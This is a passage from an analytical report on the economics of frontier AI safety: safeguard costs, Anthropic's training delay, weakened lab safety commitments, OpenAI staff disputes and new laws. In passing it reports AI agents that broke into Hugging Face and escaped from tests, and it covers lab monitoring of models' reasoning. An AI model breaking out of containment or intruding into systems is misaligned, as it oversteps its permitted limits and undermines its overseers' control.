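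A 10% increase could still hurt Anthropic against rivals with similar prices. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have identical list prices, and Lisk's estimates suggest that closed models compete mainly with each other. Cutting the overhead from 23.7% to 1% therefore made the safeguard much easier to justify commercially.

### Customers turned away

Refusing business on principle has cost Anthropic little so far, compared with its revenue. It expected to lose $150 million a year in defense contracts, which is 0.2% of its annualized third-quarter revenue, though the government's blacklisting put far more revenue at risk. Anthropic estimates that closing the account of every customer who broke its rules would cost 5–7% of revenue. Some of those customers may have broken only commercial terms, which have little to do with safety.

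Restrictions on how customers use a model can also drive some of them away. Mowshowitz mentions Fable's data retention policy as one reason Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, along with unpopular versions of Opus and strong competition from GPT-6 Astra. Revenue still grew by 47%, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the slowdown came from data retention. But each percentage point of growth was worth $116 million in revenue. If the policy reduced growth by just one point, Anthropic lost more than the roughly $68 million it would cost to run the new classifiers on all of its traffic.

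### The price of a delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The essay announced another such decision, to delay training Anthropic's next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Nolan adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then.

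The delay doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells, as Rojas notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026), so the cost is in future sales. Suppose the next model would raise revenue by 20%. Anthropic earns about $1.3 billion a week, so releasing the model six weeks late would cost it about $1.6 billion in sales, more than 20 times what the new classifiers would cost for a quarter.

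Anthropic could also fall behind competitors and lose customers. The best public closed models lead the best open-weight model by three months, so a six-week delay is nearly half of that lead. The lead over other closed providers is probably shorter. Customers who switch to a rival's newer model during the delay may adapt their software to it and stay. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

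Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, though one morning's trading less than two weeks after the company went public is weak evidence. Starting late also doesn't have to delay the release by the same amount. Anthropic could use some of the idle chips to serve customers, since it had just spent $5 billion in a quarter on computing rented at short notice.

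A company can also do more safety research without delaying its models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that can take the extra computing power from either capability research or its customers. Taking it from capability research delays new models, while taking it from customers keeps release dates the same but reduces service. In Gan's main example, the second option lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if most of the safety work happens early. That is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also slows capability research. These numbers are illustrative, and in the model a regulator chooses for the lab. A real lab that cut service would also risk losing customers to a rival that didn't.

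Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. If it alone waited 90 days, it could lose its whole lead over the best open-weight model, and no plausible cut in its safety budget would make up for that. If every developer had to wait, Anthropic would keep much more of its lead.

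## Whether competition has reduced safety investment

Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that competition doesn't always crowd out safety. But in February 2026, nine months before the delay, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, citing competition as one of its reasons. OpenAI and Google also have safety policies that make allowances for what less careful rivals do.

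### How to recognize erosion and its cause

If competition were eroding safety, developers might spend less on it, cut testing short, weaken their promises or release models before the safeguards were ready. None of these signs is conclusive alone. Suppose a developer raises its safety budget from $200 million to $300 million while its research budget doubles from $4 billion to $8 billion. Safety's share of research spending falls from 5% to 3.75%, and if the danger grows with the research, the public could be worse off. Better tools can also shorten tests, and a company may drop a promise because it was badly designed.

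The cause is harder to establish, but price competition and a race for capability should lead to different cuts. A provider that is losing customers to cheaper models needs to reduce its cost per token, so it would first cut safeguards on its cheapest models, where a few cents matter most. A provider that wants to reach the frontier first needs to save time, so it would shorten tests and avoid pauses, even on models with wide profit margins. If a provider's managers had instead changed their minds about which safety measures work, they would probably replace the old measures with new ones.

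The best evidence that price competition reduced safety investment would be an internal document linking a safety cut to margins or lost customers. A safety cut soon after a rival lowered its prices would also be suggestive. The policies and announcements below contain no evidence this direct.

### Promises before and after

Safety frameworks are developers' published policies on which tests and protections they require before training or releasing a more capable model. The table compares earlier and later wording. The later wording comes from *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) for OpenAI, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) and the rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for Anthropic, and Google DeepMind (2025) and the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) for Google.

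| Company | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023: no release of a model whose risk stays above "medium" after safeguards | 2025: if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
| Anthropic | 2025: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | 2026, on its safety recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
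| Google | 2025: the response to a dangerous model may include "putting deployment or further development on hold" | 2026: if similar models have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" |

OpenAI attached four conditions to its exception. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The announcement is useful because it would show outsiders when OpenAI used the exception. The condition about overall risk is easier to meet than it sounds, because once a rival has released a dangerous model, a second one adds less danger.

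The same revision moved persuasion out of the framework, so OpenAI now handles that risk through its other policies. Fortune (2025) reports criticism of both changes. In August 2026 OpenAI began to rewrite the framework again, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Google uses similar reasoning about marginal risk. In 2025 it allowed weaker protection of a model's weights if the model was no more capable than widely available models that had done no demonstrable harm. By 2026 it also considered rivals' safeguards when deciding whether to release a model that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. But Google has also added protections by tracking some dangers at a lower level of capability than before and adding harmful manipulation to its list of risks.

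It is sensible for one company to consider marginal risk, but if every company does so, they can all end up leaving their safeguards off. Suppose attackers need only one unguarded model. The first company to release one raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by 10 percentage points, the second by one point and the third by almost nothing. The second and third companies can each truthfully say they added little risk. But if any one of the three restored its safeguards, the risk would hardly fall, so none has much reason to do so first.

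### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic's original policy tied safety protections to capability thresholds. For example, a model capable enough to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon needed the protections that Anthropic called ASL-3. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next threshold.

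That promise already had an exception. In a footnote to the 2025 version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. It said it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

The 2026 version makes most promises to delay depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at no more than five times the cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival is close, it will delay until it either can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all relevant rivals can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. But if a close rival has weak safeguards, which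 is when competitive pressure would be greatest, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the US government had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The third reason is partly technical. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organization RAND calls the strongest security standard for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic also says that it met the ASL-3 requirements at reasonable cost, so it doesn't present the change as a response to high costs.

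Company representatives spoke more plainly about competition. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a statement to Business Insider that blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. So competition was clearly a cause, but these explanations concern how fast rivals were progressing, and Anthropic's own announcement doesn't mention prices or customers.

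Price pressure also doesn't explain the timing well. Anthropic published the new policy on February 24, before the shift to cheaper models became obvious in the summer. On February 27, it lost its Defense Department contract because it wouldn't drop its limits on military use. If Anthropic had been weakening its safety policy to protect sales, it would probably have tried harder to keep that customer.

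Anthropic made an earlier, less noticed change in May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3. It narrowed the standard's security requirements to exclude all sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Previously it had excluded only those working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that criminals were more likely to get around its safeguards from outside. That may be right, but relaxing the standard in the month it had to be met invites the suspicion that Anthropic fitted it to what it could deliver.

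### Testing time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test recent models for dangerous abilities, after allowing months for earlier ones. Its sources blamed pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI's framework update that month described a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with faster releases, alongside slower expert examinations.

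Automation can fit more testing into fewer days, since a program can try thousands of attacks overnight while a person might manage a few dozen. But some questions take a long time to answer whatever the budget. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with biological work, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer could therefore spend more on testing every year and still know less about each model when it is released.

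In October 2024 Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full assessments of a model from three months to six, with an earlier assessment if the model's effective training compute grew fourfold. It said the shorter interval had led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones. This looks like a reasonable correction, though a fast release schedule makes a six-month gap riskier.

### The dispute over OpenAI's safety staff

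In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the report and OpenAI's reply. OpenAI made the change at the end of July, weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face. It put senior staff in existing teams in charge of subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and called this streamlining before its stock market listing. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

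OpenAI told Constantin, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that the leaders for each subject reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that each subject has a different leader, but they disagree about whether a team still exists in any useful sense. The change would matter most for dangers that cross subjects, such as a model that uses its hacking skills to escape a biology test.

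On October 9 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

The researchers give a different account, Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to make sure advanced AI can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing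 material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. Researchers can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. To judge how far each account is true, outsiders would need to know what the three shared and how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same. Whatever the reason for the firings, they could make remaining staff more cautious about talking to outside evaluators. The three said they feared that OpenAI's handling of the matter had already discouraged open disagreement.

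### How far price explains these cases

The table grades each case by the strength of its link to customers' price sensitivity. The link is strong if there is evidence that a company made a cut because of prices, margins or lost customers. It is moderate if price pressure fits the timing and type of change better than other explanations do, and weak if price could have contributed but something else fits at least as well.

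| Alleged erosion | Best-supported explanation | Link to price sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exception for careless rivals | Rivals' releases | Weak |
| Shorter testing at OpenAI | Pressure to release quickly | Weak |
| Anthropic's dropped promise to pause | Rivals' speed, unclear tests, lack of regulation | Weak |
| Anthropic's narrower security standard | Change of view, or difficulty of compliance | None visible |
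| Google's allowance for marginal risk | Belief that safeguards work only if all adopt them | None visible |
| Reorganization of OpenAI's preparedness team | Streamlining before a stock market listing | Weak |
| Dismissal of three OpenAI researchers | Disputed | None visible |

The timing of OpenAI's exception most suggests a link to price competition, since it came three months after DeepSeek's cheap models arrived. But OpenAI was worried about what a rival might release, and DeepSeek had hardly moved American prices. In the case of the preparedness team, the link to prices is indirect. A company about to sell shares wants to look efficient, which would be easier if customers accepted higher prices.

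Most of these changes save time or preserve a company's freedom to act. This fits a race for capability and Zhang and colleagues' finding that customers respond far more to capability than to price. If price were the main cause, the cuts should appear in the running costs of cheap models, which safety frameworks hardly cover. A provider could reduce checks on a cheap model without changing any published promise, so these weak grades don't rule out safety cuts there.

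The evidence is clearer that customers influence how a company applies safeguards. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic said that when several temporary safeguards met its safety criteria, it would choose the one that changed customers' experience least. This didn't lower the safety standard, since every option had to meet the criteria, but it gives the people who judge whether a safeguard meets them a commercial reason to be lenient.

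Price can also affect safety because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have policies that may allow them to relax their safeguards if a rival's model with weak safeguards comes close to the frontier. Customers who switch to a cheap model help to pay for its developer's next one. If that model meets the condition, customers who switched only to save money may have contributed slightly to weaker safeguards at the company they left.

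### Where investment has grown

OpenAI made its most expensive safety decisions of 2026 after the Hugging Face break-in. In August, it found that its upcoming model, Astra, might be able to discover and exploit unknown security flaws without human guidance. It paused some internal work on the model and delayed the wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

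Under the 2025 framework, a model at that level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI applied this rule to its most important new product, so its promises evidently still constrained it to some degree after the revision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also announced more secure research environments, wider monitoring of models' written reasoning and more alignment research.

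The new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If this applies to all the research that OpenAI monitors, the same chips can do about 17% less research than before. That is a large sacrifice for a company in a race. Anthropic's latest classifiers add only 1% to the cost of serving Claude. Anthropic said in August that it saw no need for a pause of its own, so that month it was less cautious than OpenAI, despite its stronger reputation for safety.

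Anthropic's 2026 policy also adds duties. Every three to six months, the company must publish a report that describes the risks of its models and explains why it thinks their benefits justify those risks. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the board and the independent trust must approve it. Outside experts must review any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Since April, the trust has been able to demand an outside review in other cases. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals and grade its own progress.

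These duties make a weak decision easier for outsiders to notice, whereas the old promise was meant to prevent one. If Anthropic misses a goal on its roadmap, it only has to say so. In July it also narrowed the group of employees guaranteed to see the complete risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

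Both companies also disclosed their models' break-ins during the summer, and OpenAI let METR investigate and publish a detailed report. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes how the company isolates models during research, monitors them internally and reports incidents. Some of this investment was a response to embarrassing failures, and the companies would have needed better security even if they cared only about profit. The investment still counts against the claim that competition has steadily reduced spending on safety. Total budgets would settle the question, but the best available figure, Anthropic's 6% of research computing, covers a single week.

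### Paying for safety with revenue

Anthropic argues that a careful company has to stay at the frontier to do any good. It says that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Commercial success pays for the research and gives the company influence over the rest of the industry.

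Some evidence supports both benefits. Anthropic's safety work may have used about $300 million of computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice the $124 million the company raised in its first funding round. Anthropic also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies later used similar classifiers to guard against biological weapons. GovAI adds that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and Europe. Rivals might have adopted such frameworks anyway under government pressure, but Anthropic's gave them an example to copy.

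Critics reply that relying on revenue puts pressure on the company to keep making its models more capable. By Anthropic's one-week estimate, it spent about $16 of research computing on other work, mostly improving capabilities, for every $1 it spent on safety. Customers pay for those capabilities, so if the company slows down, it may lose the income meant to fund safety. Anthropic has also promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing, so it can't easily accept a smaller business. In its own policy, it admits that safety goals can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

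Anthropic's rewritten policy gave critics more reason to doubt the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. They now expect it to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. Rivals that made similar promises could also back out of them, and Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

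The November delay is evidence against the most pessimistic prediction, because a six-week delay at the frontier interferes with business plans. It also weakens Anthropic's claim that one company can't slow down alone, at least for short pauses. But Anthropic made the decision when it was earning more than OpenAI and had plenty of cash. Falling behind would be a harder test, since its policy allows it to stop waiting once it no longer has a significant lead.

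### How law changes the calculation

If only one provider pays for a safeguard, it has to raise its price while its rivals don't. If the safeguard requires a 10% increase and the elasticity of demand for that provider is 1.2 in absolute value, it loses about 11% of its sales. If a law makes every provider raise its price by 10%, customers can avoid the increase only by using less AI. With a market elasticity of 0.3, as in the earlier example of two hosts, sales would fall by about 3%.

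Liability instead makes a company pay for harm and lets it choose the safeguards. Liability can work even when it covers only part of the harm. The earlier safeguard costs 4 cents, is worth 1 cent to customers, and prevents 5 cents' worth of harm to strangers. If courts make the provider pay for 60% of that harm, the safeguard saves it 3 cents in damages. Together with the extra cent from customers, that covers the cost.

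Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent disasters that would cost more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the developer can lose only $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 million. A safeguard that halves the risk is worth $5 million a year to society but only $1 million to the developer.

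Compulsory insurance could close this gap. An insurer that had to cover the full $10 billion would charge at least $10 million a year, and if it could verify the safeguard, it could cut the premium by $5 million. The developer would then have a reason to install the safeguard. But if every developer paid the same premium regardless of its safeguards, insurance would weaken that incentive. Insurers also base premiums on past losses, and there is little loss history for AI catastrophes.

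### What the new laws require

The main laws mostly require developers to publish their plans and report failures. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), give the details for the three American states. The Next Web described the European Commission's powers in August 2026.

| Law | In force | Main provisions for developers of the most advanced models |
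|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 | Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines |

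A legal duty to publish a framework doesn't oblige a company to keep its most ambitious promises. Anthropic handles legal requirements in a separate compliance framework, so it can revise its voluntary policy without changing the document it wrote for regulators. Similarly, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice, while its Preparedness Framework includes measures the law doesn't require. These laws therefore guarantee a minimum level of openness but don't affect most of the competition over safety.

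New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, equal to about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 3% would be about $2 billion, more than the $1.6 billion in sales that a six-week delay might cost. A company considering only cost might therefore delay a release to avoid the EU fine, but it could ignore New York's.

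The European Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies' agents escaped from tests.

Two lawsuits filed in California in November could impose larger costs. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, calling it a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If California wins damages, other developers will have a financial reason to contain their agents better. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under laws against unfair business practices. According to Claims Journal, they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Such an order would end the race among those five companies, but not the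 competition from Chinese developers.

### Cheap models that other companies host

The American state laws apply to large developers, and a company that rents out Kimi or DeepSeek on its own computers hasn't developed either model. Smaller developers may also fall below New York's revenue threshold of $500 million a year. Even if a Chinese developer is large enough, a state can't easily inspect it or collect a fine.

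The EU law reaches further because it covers foreign developers that offer their models in Europe. It exempts freely available open models from some of the paperwork, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. The Commission can restrict a model's sale, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. A host that leaves a model unchanged also has fewer duties than the developer.

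For now, this gap in the law gives cheap models only a small price advantage. Publishing frameworks, reporting incidents and paying auditors are mostly fixed costs. If they came to $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and hardly any customers would leave over a price difference that small. But a law that required closed providers to run a safeguard as expensive as Anthropic's first classifiers could raise their prices by around 10% while hosts of open-weight models paid nothing. Price-sensitive customers would then have another reason to move to models without the safeguard.

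Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring commercial hosts to screen requests too. Every seller of access would then have a similar running cost, regardless of who trained the model. The rule would still not cover companies that run a model on their own machines, or anyone who downloads the weights to plan an attack.
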